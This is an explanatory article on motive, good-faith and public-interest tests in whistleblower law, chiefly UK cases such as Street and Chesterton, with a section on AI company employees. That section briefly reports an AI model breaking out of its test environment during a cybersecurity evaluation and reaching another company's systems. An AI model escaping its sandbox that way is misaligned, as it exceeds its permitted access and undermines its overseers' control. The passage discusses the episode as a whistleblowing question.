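# Good faith, motive and public-interest tests for whistleblowers, with their effects on AI employees

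## What a motive test is and where it sits in whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for making certain reports about wrongdoing or danger at work. Lawyers call such a report a protected disclosure. Most of the conditions for protection concern the report's subject, the grounds for it and the person who received it. A motive test, by contrast, makes some part of the outcome depend on why the whistleblower spoke up, whether from a sense of duty, anger at a manager or the hope of money.

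Legal systems disagree about whether to have a motive test. In 2013 the United Kingdom dropped good faith as a condition of protection and added a requirement that the whistleblower reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest. Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, protection does not depend on the person's motive. United States statutes mostly require a reasonable belief, though some still use the term "good faith". The meaning of "whistleblower" is also disputed. In *Emerging criminal and human rights issues related to whistleblowing*, Apostolakis asks whether the word applies only to people who act from conscience or also to those who report for money or revenge. The definition Apostolakis describes as widely accepted does not mention motive. It covers any current or former member of an organisation who discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who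 may be able to act.

Suppose a nurse who dislikes her manager notices from the drug charts that he has repeatedly given patients the wrong dose. She reports this to the hospital's chief pharmacist. Her report is entirely true, but she makes it mainly because she wants him gone. A month later the hospital dismisses her.

### The steps of a claim

Statutes differ in wording and order, but a claim usually has six steps, and a worker who fails any of the first five gets nothing.

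1. The claimant must be a covered person. Employees almost always are. Consultants, agency staff, volunteers and job applicants have protection in some systems and none in others.
2. The report must have protected content, that is, information about a kind of wrongdoing or danger that the law lists. Crimes, breaches of legal duty and threats to health or safety are typical entries, and wrong doses plainly threaten health. Digging for proof is a separate matter from reporting. A guide to UK law on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, mentions an employee who hacked into a computer system to show that his security concerns were sound; the hacking did not count as a disclosure.
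3. The worker must hold the required belief. In most modern laws this is a reasonable belief: one that the person actually held and had adequate grounds for, even if it proved wrong. A witness before the Canadian Parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca (2023), described it as a genuine belief with which peers of similar knowledge and experience could agree, though they need not. Another nurse who read the same charts could easily agree with this one.
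4. The report must go to a permitted recipient. Laws commonly make it easiest to report to the employer, harder to go to a regulator and hardest to go to the press. The nurse stayed inside the hospital.
5. The employer must have punished the worker because of the disclosure. Dismissal is the obvious punishment, but refusing a reference can count too. The nurse has to connect her dismissal with her report, and the fact that one followed the other may not be enough.
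6. The worker then receives a remedy, usually money for lost earnings and sometimes for injured feelings. Some tribunals can also order the employer to go on paying the salary until the case is over.

### Motive, belief, truth and the employer's reason

None of these steps involves the nurse's dislike of her manager. People easily bring it in anyway because they confuse four things that a tribunal has to keep separate. Her motive is her wish to get rid of him. Her belief is that he gave wrong doses and that patients could be harmed. The truth of the report depends on what he did. The employer's reason is why the hospital dismissed her, and the people who made that decision have the evidence for it.

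Any one of these can change while the others stay the same. If the nurse had misread the charts, her report would be untrue, but her belief might still be reasonable. If she had invented the errors, her report would be a knowing falsehood, which even motive-neutral laws do not protect. If the hospital had dismissed her for stealing medicines and her report had played no part, her claim over the dismissal would fail even though her disclosure was protected.

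A recent British case, the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited t/a Jenner's* (2026), depended on these distinctions. The claimant was an accountant who resented having a sub-contractor review her work. She looked him up in the public register of companies and found that he was disqualified from acting as a company director but was still listed as a director of a company associated with his wife. She told her employer, which dismissed her three days later. The first tribunal held that she had acted in her own interest, to undermine a man she was in conflict with, and that she had not proved any offence or breach.

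On appeal, Lord Fairley, the appeal tribunal's president, found errors in both conclusions. Even if her only motive was to discredit the sub-contractor, the first tribunal still had to decide whether she genuinely believed that her disclosure was in the public interest, and whether that belief was reasonable for someone in her position. She also did not have to prove the wrongdoing, but she did have to reasonably believe that the information tended to show it.

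She lost the claim over her dismissal anyway. The first tribunal had found that the principal reason for the dismissal was her performance and her inability to work with the sub-contractor, and most of the documents about her mistakes predated the disclosure. Her separate claim, about ill-treatment short of dismissal, went back to a new tribunal. UK law applies a looser test of the employer's reason to that kind of claim, requiring only that the disclosure had more than a trivial influence on how the employer treated her.

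Employers also confuse the four things. The Court of Appeal's *Beatt v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2017) concerned a hospital cardiologist whom the trust regarded as a trouble-maker, unfairly set against his colleagues. The court accepted that the trust's managers might honestly have believed that he made his disclosures in bad faith, but this did not help the trust. An employer's reason for dismissing someone depends on what was in the employer's mind, but the tribunal decides objectively whether the disclosure was protected, and an employer that gets this wrong bears the risk. The court added that an employer can all too easily let its view of a "difficult colleague" cloud its judgement of the disclosure.

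An employer might argue that it punished the worker for the motive behind the report, not for the report itself. This argument has succeeded in discrimination law. In a 2008 decision that the Employment Appeal Tribunal discussed in *Mr R A Saad v Southampton University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2018), the prison service had dismissed a man who brought race discrimination proceedings in order to harass it. The appeal judges held that he was dismissed for the harassment, not for bringing the claim. If courts freely accepted this argument in whistleblowing cases, they could still examine workers' motives when deciding causation, even after a legislature had abolished its motive test.

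### Where motive can change the outcome

A whistleblower's motive can bar protection, determine whether a purpose condition is met, bring the claim within an exclusion for personal grievances, reduce compensation, or count informally as evidence about the whistleblower's honesty. The nurse would lose much more under some of these than under others.

When a motive test acts as a bar, a worker who fails it loses all protection. Under such a rule the worker must act in good faith, which requires both an honest belief in the report and no ulterior motive. The UK had a rule of this kind before 2013. In the leading case, *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre*, the claimant reasonably believed what she reported but acted mainly out of antagonism towards a manager, and the Court of Appeal agreed that she had no protection. One of the judges reasoned that the statute existed so that workers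 could get wrongs put right, and that a person whose predominant motive lay elsewhere fell outside its purpose. A nurse who reported a danger to patients mainly because she disliked her manager would also lose protection, even though the patients are in the same danger whatever her motive. Some courts reject this approach. In *Tyrone Lawson v. Bowie State University*, the Court of Appeals of Maryland held that a personal motive is not enough by itself to remove an employee's protection.

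In some laws, "good faith" requires only an honest belief in the report and sets no test of motive, and the difference can decide a case. Mr Saad, a trainee heart surgeon, complained of a discriminatory remark that he believed a consultant had made about him four years earlier. He made the complaint the day before an assessment he was likely to fail. The first tribunal found that he believed the allegation, though without reasonable grounds, and that he mainly wanted to delay the assessment. Because of those findings, his whistleblowing claim failed under the old rule. His claim under equality law, which withdraws protection from false allegations made in "bad faith", succeeded on appeal because "bad faith" there meant dishonesty, and he had honestly believed what he alleged.

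A purpose condition is narrower than a general bar. It requires that the worker make the disclosure for a stated purpose, or that they not make it for personal gain. The UK applies one to disclosures to the press and similar outsiders, which the worker must not make for personal gain, according to the guide on Mondaq. The nurse could meet this condition even if she loathed her manager, because spite is not personal gain, but she would fail it if she sold the story to a newspaper.

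An exclusion of personal grievances covers complaints about the worker's own treatment or contract that affect nobody else in a significant way. It would apply if the nurse complained that her manager gave her all the worst shifts, but not if she reported wrong doses, because those affect patients. The exclusion looks like a rule about subject matter, but a tribunal can turn it into a test of motive by treating a report as private because it came up during a quarrel, which is poor evidence about who suffers from the wrongdoing. The first tribunal in the accountant's case did this, relying on guidance that whistleblower protection is not meant for disclosures made in private workplace disputes.

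A reduction of compensation, by contrast, applies only after the worker has won. UK tribunals can cut an award by up to 25% if the worker did not make the protected disclosure in good faith, so the nurse could lose up to £10,000 of a £40,000 award. The law firm Willans, in *The significance of good faith & public interest in whistleblowing claims* (2026), calls this power a substantial financial deterrent, but offers no evidence that workers know about it when they decide whether to speak.

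Legislators cannot completely exclude motive as evidence about honesty, because every system needs some way to catch knowing falsehoods, and a person with a grudge has a reason to lie. In Mr Saad's case, the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that a tribunal might infer from a worker's ulterior purpose that he had lied or had not cared whether his allegation was true. But it cautioned that an employee may be reluctant to raise a genuine complaint and do so only when someone criticises his own work, in which case the suspicious timing is not a sign of dishonesty. The weight of evidence about motive depends on what other evidence there is. In the nurse's case, the drug charts show the doses regardless of the feud.

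### Why the question bears on AI

Workers at AI companies often lack concrete evidence like a drug chart. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about serious risks. They objected that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated" (Bullock and Arnold 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*).

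Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with a hypothetical company that trains a model that beats its rivals on many benchmarks. A routine internal safety test then shows that a user who gets round the model's restrictions could have it plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to evade, and it publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal, and they doubt that an employee dismissed for reporting it confidentially to a government agency would have any legal recourse. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, raise the same doubt about a real event. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems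 of Hugging Face, another AI company. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger protection, find it unclear whether US law would have covered an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

Anyone can check the nurse's claim by comparing the prescribed dose with the chart, but no comparable standard sets how much hacking ability makes a model too dangerous to release. A court hearing the AI employee's claim would have to judge a forecast, partly by considering her expertise, her earlier predictions and her general opinions about AI. That inquiry could easily extend to her quarrels with managers and her next job. Motive may therefore matter more in AI cases than in hospital cases, even under a statute that never mentions it.

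Material for such arguments is easy to find, since some AI researchers hold strong public views about their employers. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, left Google in October 2026 over its military work. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that he says he made a formal protected disclosure the month before about a clause forbidding him ever to criticise the company. His views on military contracts don't affect the wording of the clause, which a tribunal could read for itself. A tribunal would have no such document to check if the disclosure were a warning about what a model might do next year.

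The employer's reason can be just as hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The dispute is about the company's motives, so an inquiry into hers would not settle it.

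A legislature can address some of the worries behind motive tests without testing motive. Bullock and Arnold concede that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. The US bill they support, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, addresses that risk by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, made inside the company or to the appropriate officials. It would not cover disclosures to the media or, probably, fears about highly speculative harms. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill was still pending in early November 2026, after an attempt in late September to speed it through the Senate.

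Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) reports that the British government is consulting on whether the statutory list of wrongdoing covers the risks of AI. The list already includes danger to health or safety, even if no law is broken. But according to the Mondaq guide, a worker who relies on a future failure must reasonably believe that it is more likely than not to happen. A researcher who fears an unlikely catastrophe would therefore have to argue that the danger already exists.

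## Judging good faith under UK law, before and after 2013

The UK's whistleblowing rules come from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added Part 4A to the Employment Rights Act 1996 and took effect on 2 July 1999. For the next fourteen years, a worker who met every other condition could lose the claim because of their motive. For disclosures made since 25 June 2013, such a worker can win the claim but may receive less money.

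### What the 1998 Act required

Part 4A set out six routes for a disclosure. Workers could go to their employer, a legal adviser, a regulator on an official list or, in some cases, a government minister. The other two routes let them go to anyone else, such as a newspaper or a funding body, if they met a longer set of conditions or if the failure was exceptionally serious. The Act required good faith on every route except the legal adviser's. The Act never defined the term, as the government acknowledged in the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013).

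The wording allowed two readings of "good faith". To make an ordinary disclosure to outsiders, a worker had to act in good faith, reasonably believe that the information was substantially true, and not act for personal gain, a condition that still exists. The worker also needed a reason for going outside, such as fear of punishment, fear that someone would destroy the evidence, or an earlier report of the same matter to the employer or regulator. The disclosure also had to be reasonable in all the circumstances. Because the law listed belief in the truth as a separate condition, good faith seemed to mean more than honesty. But it also listed personal gain separately, which could suggest that Parliament had named the bad motive it wanted to exclude and did not mean to disqualify workers for other motives.

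### Street and the predominant motive

The courts chose between these readings in the case of Mrs Street, who had worked since 1989 as an administrator at the Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre. The centre was a non-profit body that advised unemployed and low-paid people with money from local councils. According to the Employment Appeal Tribunal's judgment in *Street v. Derbyshire Unemployed Workers Centre* (2003), she wrote to the treasurer of Chesterfield Borough Council, one of the funders, about her manager, Mr Hampton. She alleged that he had a secret account, had taken improper foreign trips, and often told her to do other organisations' work in the centre's time. She also showed the first letter to a councillor who was no longer allowed into the centre.

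The centre's management committee asked another councillor to investigate. He cleared Mr Hampton and described the allegations as serious mischief-making. The centre then dismissed Mrs Street in January 2001 for gross misconduct and breach of trust.

The employment tribunal found that she met all the conditions for a disclosure to outsiders except good faith. It found that she had acted out of personal antagonism towards Mr Hampton, largely because of how she thought he had treated other people, including the councillor. The tribunal also held her failure to co-operate with the treasurer or the centre after sending her letters against her.

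Her barrister argued on appeal that good faith meant only an honest intention. He accepted that nobody could spread a known falsehood in good faith, but said that a worker who believed the allegations met the test. The centre's barrister replied that the Act did not cover a disclosure made from a grudge. The appeal tribunal agreed with the centre. It said that a person could believe an allegation and still promote it out of antagonism, and it thought that the motive could change the character of an action. It relied on Lord Denning, who had said in a 1972 case that railway workers broke their contracts if they followed the rule book to cause chaos, though it conceded that the context was different. It also relied on the Act's title, reasoning that Parliament meant to promote the public interest and that a grudge worked against that.

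Under discrimination law, which the appeal tribunal quoted but did not follow, an allegation lost protection only if it was both false and made in bad faith. That test applied to the equality claim of Mr Saad, the trainee surgeon. After *Street*, by contrast, a whistleblower could lose protection for a true report because of spite alone.

The appeal tribunal had compared only a faultless disclosure with one made purely out of antagonism. In July 2004 the Court of Appeal considered the cases in between in *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre*. According to Personnel Today's *Court of Appeal makes motive paramount in whistleblowing cases* (2004), the court accepted that whistleblowers often have mixed motives and held that a disclosure lost protection only if an ulterior motive was the "dominant or predominant" one. A worker who was angry with a manager but mainly wanted the wrong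 put right was therefore still protected. The court dismissed Mrs Street's appeal because the tribunal had found that antagonism was her main motive, if not her only one, and the judges would not disturb that finding of fact. She lost even though, according to Brightmine's *Public interest disclosure*, she believed her allegations and had not acted for gain.

After the loss, she still had an ordinary claim of unfair dismissal. The appeal tribunal had sent it back to the employment tribunal, which had wrongly refused to consider it. In an ordinary claim, the employer must show a fair reason for the dismissal, whether or not anyone blew the whistle. But workers need a minimum period of service to bring one, and the law at the time limited the compensation.

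### Who had to prove bad faith

The Court of Appeal had told tribunals to rank a worker's motives but had not said which side had to prove the ranking. The Employment Appeal Tribunal addressed that question a few months later in *Lucas v Chichester Diocesan Housing Association Ltd* (2005).

Ms Lucas co-ordinated a publicly funded computing project in east Brighton. On 19 June 2003 she told a director of the housing association that managed it that money from the project's grant was going to a different project, and that the project was renting premises outside the area it was supposed to serve. Jill Mercer, the consultant who had hired her, dismissed her the following month. The employment tribunal accepted that both allegations were true, but rejected her claim because it thought she had spoken up to spite Ms Mercer for reducing her hours. It quoted the appeal tribunal's remarks in *Street*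 about grudges.

The dates did not support this. When Ms Lucas made her disclosure on 19 June, she believed she had an agreement to work 20 or 21 hours a week until the end of September. Ms Mercer did not tell her until 30 June that her hours would fall to 16 from the next day. The hearing notes also gave no sign that anyone had put the accusation of spite to her in cross-examination. The employer had argued a different motive, that she wanted to protect the budget that paid for her hours, and had not raised antagonism in its formal response to the claim. The appeal tribunal called it unfair that she had lost solely on a point nobody had put to her. It ruled that she had met the conditions for protection and sent the case back for a finding on why Ms Mercer had dismissed her.

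The appeal tribunal only partly settled who had the burden of proof. The employer had to prove its reason for the dismissal. A worker with less than a year's service, like Ms Lucas, had to establish that the tribunal could hear the case, which it could if the evidence as a whole showed that the disclosure was the reason for the dismissal. For bad faith, the appeal tribunal placed no formal burden on either side and told tribunals to decide the main motive from all the evidence. But the evidence had to be cogent, because bad faith is "a surprising and unusual feature of working relationships". An employer that wanted to allege it should say so in advance and put it directly to the worker. In practice, weak evidence was therefore mostly a risk for the employer.

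The Employment Appeal Tribunal later softened one of these safeguards. In *Meares v Medway Primary Care Trust* (2010), it held that a hearing could be fair without specific advance notice of the allegation, as long as the worker heard its substance and had a proper chance to answer it. In *Soh v Imperial College of Science, Technology & Medicine*, it also held that a worker's allegation is not necessarily in bad faith just because it is made in response to a complaint.

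The appeal judges in *Street* allowed tribunals to consider conduct before and after the disclosure, but only as evidence of the worker's motive when she made it. The order of events is often the best evidence, as in *Lucas*, because a grievance that arose after the disclosure can't have motivated it. A worker's own account of her motives is weaker evidence, because someone who acted from spite is unlikely to admit it.

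### The criticism from the Shipman Inquiry

The best-known criticism of the *Street* rule came from Dame Janet Smith, who led the public inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed many of his elderly patients over a period of years. The inquiry examined why nobody had stopped him, and its Fifth Report discussed the 1998 Act in the light of *Street*. Skadden's *Whistleblower Protection in the UK*, a law firm's memorandum on the 2013 changes, summarises her objection that the good faith requirement directed attention to the messenger and away from the message. She thought that encouraging disclosures would serve the public interest even where the messenger's motives "might not have been entirely altruistic".

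In Shipman's own case, a colleague who detested him and reported an unusual number of deaths could have saved as many lives as a colleague who liked him. The *Street* rule would have protected only the one who liked him, and both would have had to wonder before reporting how a tribunal might rank their motives.

The formal recommendation was more cautious. In the Shipman Inquiry's *Recommendations* (2005), Dame Janet asked the government to consider amending the 1998 Act to give more protection to people who disclose information in the public interest, but she did not mention good faith there. She also proposed that trained staff first sort complaints about family doctors by whether they arose from a purely private grievance or raised questions about the quality of care. She wanted the health service to treat concerns from fellow professionals in the same way. Such a system can separate private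 quarrels from public dangers largely by the content of the complaint.

Skadden's lawyers give another reason to doubt the old test. They write that in several failed claims the relationship between worker and employer had broken down, and that the employer's own conduct was often connected to the tension. If an employer ignores a warning and then treats the worker badly, the worker will probably become hostile. Under *Street*, the employer could then use that hostility to argue that any later disclosure was not made in good faith.

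### Parkins and complaints about one's own contract

The government's reason for changing the law came from *Parkins v Sodexho*, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal decided in 2001, and had little to do with spite. Mr Parkins worked for Sodexho, a services company, for a little over three months in 2000 before it dismissed him without notice, Personnel Today reported. On one of his jobs he used a buffing machine in the evenings with no supervisor on site, and according to the appeal judgment his instructions were to telephone one elsewhere if anything went wrong. He said the company dismissed him because he had complained about this.

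He had not worked there long enough to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. A whistleblowing claim needs no minimum service, so he argued that he had made a protected disclosure. The 1998 Act covered information about a breach of "any legal obligation". He said that his contract entitled him to adequate supervision and that a breach of contract was a breach of a legal obligation. The employment tribunal thought this fell outside the "letter or spirit" of the Act. According to Personnel Today, the appeal tribunal disagreed because Parliament had drafted the provision broadly.

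Mr Parkins's complaint touched on safety, but under the reasoning in his case any worker could present an underpaid bonus or a refused day's leave as a breach of a legal obligation and so claim whistleblower protection. In *Whistleblowing*, a 2017 paper for the barristers' chambers 11KBW, Andrew Blake writes that the case opened up the possibility that almost any grievance might count. Workers had a strong financial reason to claim this protection, because a successful whistleblower's compensation for dismissal has no upper limit. The government wrote in its Explanatory Notes, without giving figures, that the decision had led to claims which workers would not otherwise have brought, contrary to the intention of the Act.

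The good-faith test that the Court of Appeal laid down in *Street* was badly suited to filtering out such claims, although the appeal tribunal in *Parkins* had earlier thought that they were unlikely to succeed without good faith, according to the barrister Jack Feeny. Under the *Street* test, tribunals had to decide whether the worker mainly wanted to remedy the wrong. A worker who complains about his own missing holiday pay wants exactly that, and may have no ulterior motive. Yet the same test excluded Mrs Street, whose allegations concerned the use of public money. To exclude private disputes, a legislature needs a rule about whom the wrongdoing affects, or at least about whom the worker believes it affects.

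### How Parliament arrived at the 2013 rule

The government put a public-interest requirement into the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Bill but at first kept the good-faith requirement as well. Several members of the House of Lords objected. On 10 December 2012 the Labour peer Lord Touhig moved an amendment to remove good faith, which he presented as little more than tidying up (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Touhig*, 2012). Lord Low supported him with a more substantial argument. He said Parliament had left a public-interest test out of the 1998 Act because it regarded good faith as the safeguard, so adding the test while keeping good faith would double the hurdles for whistleblowers (Hansard, *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Bill Debate*, 2012).

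The minister, Lord Marland, did not accept the amendment that day. Hansard's *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Bill* records him telling peers that the government did not reject Dame Janet Smith's findings but regarded motive as "a relevant issue". The government then introduced a compromise amendment of its own, which removed good faith from the conditions for protection but let tribunals consider it when setting compensation. Blake's paper attributes the change to the government's concern that a double requirement might make workers less willing to speak up.

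In February 2013 Baroness Turner told the Lords that the Trades Union Congress feared courts might read the new public-interest test as excluding disclosures about health and safety at work (Hansard, *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Bill Debate*, 2013). An unguarded machine, for example, may endanger only the few people who use it. But Skadden's lawyers expected that breaches of safety law would rarely fall outside the public interest.

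The employers' side objected that the compromise would invite spurious claims. Max Winthorp, head of employment at the law firm SRF Legal, made this argument to Personnel Today when the government published its amendment. Workers could bring a whistleblowing claim from their first day, with no cap on compensation, whereas an ordinary claim by then required two years' service. He thought this gave new employees every incentive to make questionable disclosures to gain job protection. He doubted that a 25% deduction would deter anyone, and he expected tribunals to struggle to decide what is in the public interest when an employee is plainly acting in bad faith.

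This is partly persuasive, because a worker who expects to be dismissed has a reason to find something to report, and losing a quarter of a large award is much better than having no claim. But removing the good faith requirement did not create that incentive. It exists because claims need no minimum length of service and awards have no cap, which had attracted Mr Parkins while good faith was still required. A tribunal can also reject a fabricated report without considering motive, because the worker does not reasonably believe it. The remaining case is a new employee who looks for a reason to complain and finds real wrongdoing. Winthorp regards such a claim as an abuse, but on Dame Janet's reasoning the law should encourage it, since the public learns of the wrongdoing whatever the employee's motive.

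### Sections 17 and 18

The Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 made the change in two sections. Section 17 added the words "is made in the public interest and" to the definition of a disclosure that qualifies for protection. The worker must now reasonably believe both that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing. The Explanatory Notes give the example of a worker who does not receive the correct holiday pay, which the government regarded as a personal matter even if it breaches the contract. Courts have since had to work out how many people a matter must affect, and how seriously, before a worker can reasonably believe that disclosing it is in the public interest.

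Section 18 removed the good-faith requirement from all five routes that had it and replaced it with two matching powers to reduce compensation, one for dismissal because of a protected disclosure and the other for ill-treatment short of dismissal. Under either power, a tribunal that finds the worker did not disclose in good faith may reduce the award by up to 25%, but only if it considers a reduction "just and equitable". Ireland has a similar reduction.

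The date of the disclosure decides which law applies. Disclosures made before 25 June 2013 still had to be in good faith, even if the hearing took place years later, so the Employment Appeal Tribunal was still considering the old test in Mr Saad's case in 2018.

### Applying the reduction

A tribunal considers the reduction only after it has found that the worker reasonably believed the disclosure was in the public interest and showed wrongdoing, and that the employer dismissed or mistreated the worker because of it. The tribunal then has three decisions left to make.

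The tribunal first has to make a finding about motive. Neither the 1998 Act nor the 2013 Act defines good faith, but the Explanatory Notes to the 2013 Act refer to *Street* for its meaning. On that reading, a worker lacks good faith if their predominant motive was something other than remedying the wrong. Honesty is unlikely to be the issue at this stage, because an invented allegation would already have failed. The reduction therefore affects people who were honest, had adequate grounds and reasonably thought they were serving the public interest, but who acted mainly for another reason. The safeguards in *Lucas* make equal sense here. An employer that wants a reduction should say what the ulterior motive was, support it with good evidence and give the worker a fair chance to answer.

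A tribunal that finds bad faith may reduce the worker's compensation only if it considers a reduction just and equitable, and Parliament gave it no list of factors for deciding this. A worker could argue that the wrongdoing was serious, that the report was accurate, or that the employer had caused the hostility by ignoring earlier warnings. An employer could reply that the worker had kept the information for months and used it only when it would do a rival the most damage. Both arguments concern fairness between the parties, and a tribunal could reasonably accept either.

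The third decision is the size of the cut, from nothing to 25%. Feeny raises the question of whether a tribunal could instead award nothing, using its older, general power to award whatever compensation for dismissal it considers just and equitable. That would be hard to reconcile with section 18, in which Parliament set a specific limit on cuts for bad faith. The limit would be pointless if a tribunal could take away the remaining 75% for the same reason under its general power.

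Suppose a senior engineer at an AI company tells her employer that a manager has concealed the results of a safety test, and the company dismisses her for it. The tribunal finds that she had good grounds for the allegation and reasonably believed that reporting it was in the public interest, but that she did so mainly because the manager had blocked her promotion. Her lost earnings are large, and the tribunal assesses the award for her dismissal at £800,000.

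If she made the disclosure today, the tribunal could deduct at most £200,000 for bad faith, leaving her with £600,000. A 10% cut would leave her with £720,000, and if the tribunal considered any reduction unjust, she would keep the full amount. Before 25 June 2013, the same finding about her motive would have defeated her whistleblowing claim. If she had worked there long enough, she might still have won an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, but compensation for that was capped at £74,200 in June 2013.

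The change also matters before a case reaches a tribunal. Suppose the engineer's lawyer is confident about everything except motive and puts the chance of a bad-faith finding at 40%. Under the old law the claim was worth £480,000 on average, because she had a 60% chance of £800,000 and otherwise got nothing. Under the present law it is worth at least £720,000, even if a bad-faith finding always led to the full deduction. An employer deciding whether to settle would do the same calculation. Proof of a grudge could have saved this company £800,000 under the old law but would save it at most £200,000 now, so the company has less reason to search her messages for insults about the manager.

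That is still enough to pay for a search of the engineer's messages, and her employer could also use the results to argue that she never thought about the public interest. Feeny expected motive to remain "the battleground" after 2013 because a worker absorbed in a quarrel may never have considered it. If the messages persuaded the tribunal that the engineer hadn't, she would lose the whole £800,000.

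## Applying the UK public-interest test

The engineer at the AI company could lose her whole £800,000 if her messages show that she never considered the public interest, so it matters exactly what she needed to believe. Parliament did not define "in the public interest" when it added the words in 2013, and the courts have worked out their meaning case by case. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Dobbie v Felton (t/a Feltons Solicitors)* (2021), Judge James Tayler called the Court of Appeal's 2017 decision in *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* the leading authority on the phrase.

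### The questions for the tribunal

In *Chesterton*, Lord Justice Underhill separated what the worker believed from whether that belief was reasonable. Judges had previously tended to treat these as one question, as Lord Justice Bean observed in the Court of Appeal's *Ibrahim v HCA International* (2019). A tribunal must answer both questions and a third about wrongdoing.

1. When the worker spoke up, did they believe that the disclosure was in the public interest? The belief must be genuine, and the worker must have held it at the time.
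2. Was that belief reasonable? People can reasonably disagree about what is in the public interest. The tribunal may form its own view, but it must not decide the case by putting that view in place of the worker's.
3. Did the worker also reasonably believe that the information tended to show a listed kind of wrongdoing or danger? The list covers crimes, breaches of legal obligations, miscarriages of justice, danger to anyone's health or safety, damage to the environment and, since April 2026, sexual harassment. It also covers the deliberate concealment of information about any of these. The worker must have given enough specific facts to be capable of showing the wrongdoing.

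The worker's barristers in *Ibrahim* argued that a worker doesn't have to think in the words of the statute, and need only believe that the disclosure would serve some wider interest. Underhill's reasoning supports them. He wrote that the essential distinction is between disclosures that serve the worker's own private or personal interest and those that serve a wider one.

The worker's reasons for the belief matter less than whether she held it. Suppose the engineer, when she reported the hidden test results, thought only that the company was misleading its customers. At the hearing two years later, she adds that hospitals had been planning to use the model. The tribunal may decide that she wasn't thinking of hospitals when she made the report, but she doesn't lose for that reason, because she did believe that her disclosure served people other than herself. The tribunal could even rely on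 the hospitals' plans in finding her belief reasonable. But if she can't credibly explain why she thought the disclosure was in the public interest, the tribunal may doubt that she thought so.

### Chesterton and its four factors

Mohamed Nurmohamed was the director of the Mayfair office of Chestertons, a London estate agency. According to Estates Gazette's *Court upholds ruling in favour of Chestertons whistleblower*, new investors bought into the firm in 2011, and a review of its commission payments followed. In early 2013 the firm began tying commission largely to whether each department achieved its budgeted profits. Mr Nurmohamed expected to lose a lot of money and objected, but in February he accepted the system with some changes.

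He then monitored the firm's internal accounts. On 14 August 2013 he met the director responsible for the London area and showed her discrepancies that, he said, made the Mayfair office look less profitable than it was and so reduced the commission due. He said he told her this affected the earnings of more than 100 senior managers. He believed the firm was deliberately misstating between £2 million and £3 million of costs and liabilities across all its offices and departments. Chestertons dismissed him on 17 October.

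The firm argued that he had complained only about his own commission, but the tribunal accepted his evidence and rejected that argument. The issue on appeal was whether he could reasonably believe that the disclosure was in the public interest. He clearly had a private interest in the accounts, as did the other managers, so the Court of Appeal had to decide whether a private interest becomes a public one simply because other workers share it.

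Underhill rejected a test that depended only on whether more than one person stood to benefit. He called it "mechanistic", because a worker's rights would then depend on the chance circumstances of colleagues. But he did not rule out that a breach of employment contracts could be a matter of public interest if enough employees shared the interest. He expected tribunals to be cautious about reaching that conclusion, because Parliament had meant to keep private workplace disputes out of whistleblower law. Mr Nurmohamed's barrister had suggested four factors, which Underhill thought "may be a useful tool".

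One factor is the number of people whose interests the disclosure serves. Mr Nurmohamed could point to more than 100 managers, so the matter went well beyond his own pay. Given Underhill's caution, it would not have been safe to rely on that number alone. He thought numbers mattered partly because a breach of contract that affects more people is more likely to have some other feature that engages the public interest.

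The tribunal should also consider the nature of the interests and how far the wrongdoing affects them. A direct threat to something important counts for more than a marginal effect on something trivial. The managers stood to lose part of their earnings, which mattered to them, but the loss did not endanger the public, so on this factor alone the disclosure looks like a large pay dispute.

The nature of the wrongdoing helped Mr Nurmohamed much more. Deliberate wrongdoing is more likely to be a matter of public interest than a mistake that affects the same number of people, and he alleged deliberate misstatements worth millions of pounds. Underhill said that if the misstatements had been in the statutory accounts, which companies must produce by law, disclosing them would "unquestionably" have been in the public interest. The position was less clear because the accounts were internal, but internal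 accounts feed into the statutory ones.

The remaining factor is the identity of the alleged wrongdoer. Underhill described Chestertons as a very substantial and prominent business in the London property market. The barrister himself warned against taking this factor too far. It would be odd if workers could report a danger at a large firm but had to overlook the same danger at a small one.

The court upheld the decision in Mr Nurmohamed's favour. The deliberate wrongdoing and the false accounts mattered most. If a software error had cut the same managers' commission by the same amount, and the accounts had been correct, a worker who reported the error could still have argued that the number of managers was enough, but the case would have been much weaker. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* also summarises the decision as giving more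 weight to the character of the interest than to the number of people who share it.

A complaint about a worker's own contract can therefore qualify. For example, doctors who complain about excessive hours are protecting themselves, but tired doctors also endanger patients. The government intended this. When a Commons committee considered the 2013 reform, the minister, Norman Lamb, opposed an amendment that would have excluded breaches of any private contractual obligation owed solely to the worker, saying that such breaches might have wider implications. He also said that contracts were only part of the problem, because Mr Parkins could have presented his complaint as a minor breach of safety law.

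### Why the worker need not be public-spirited

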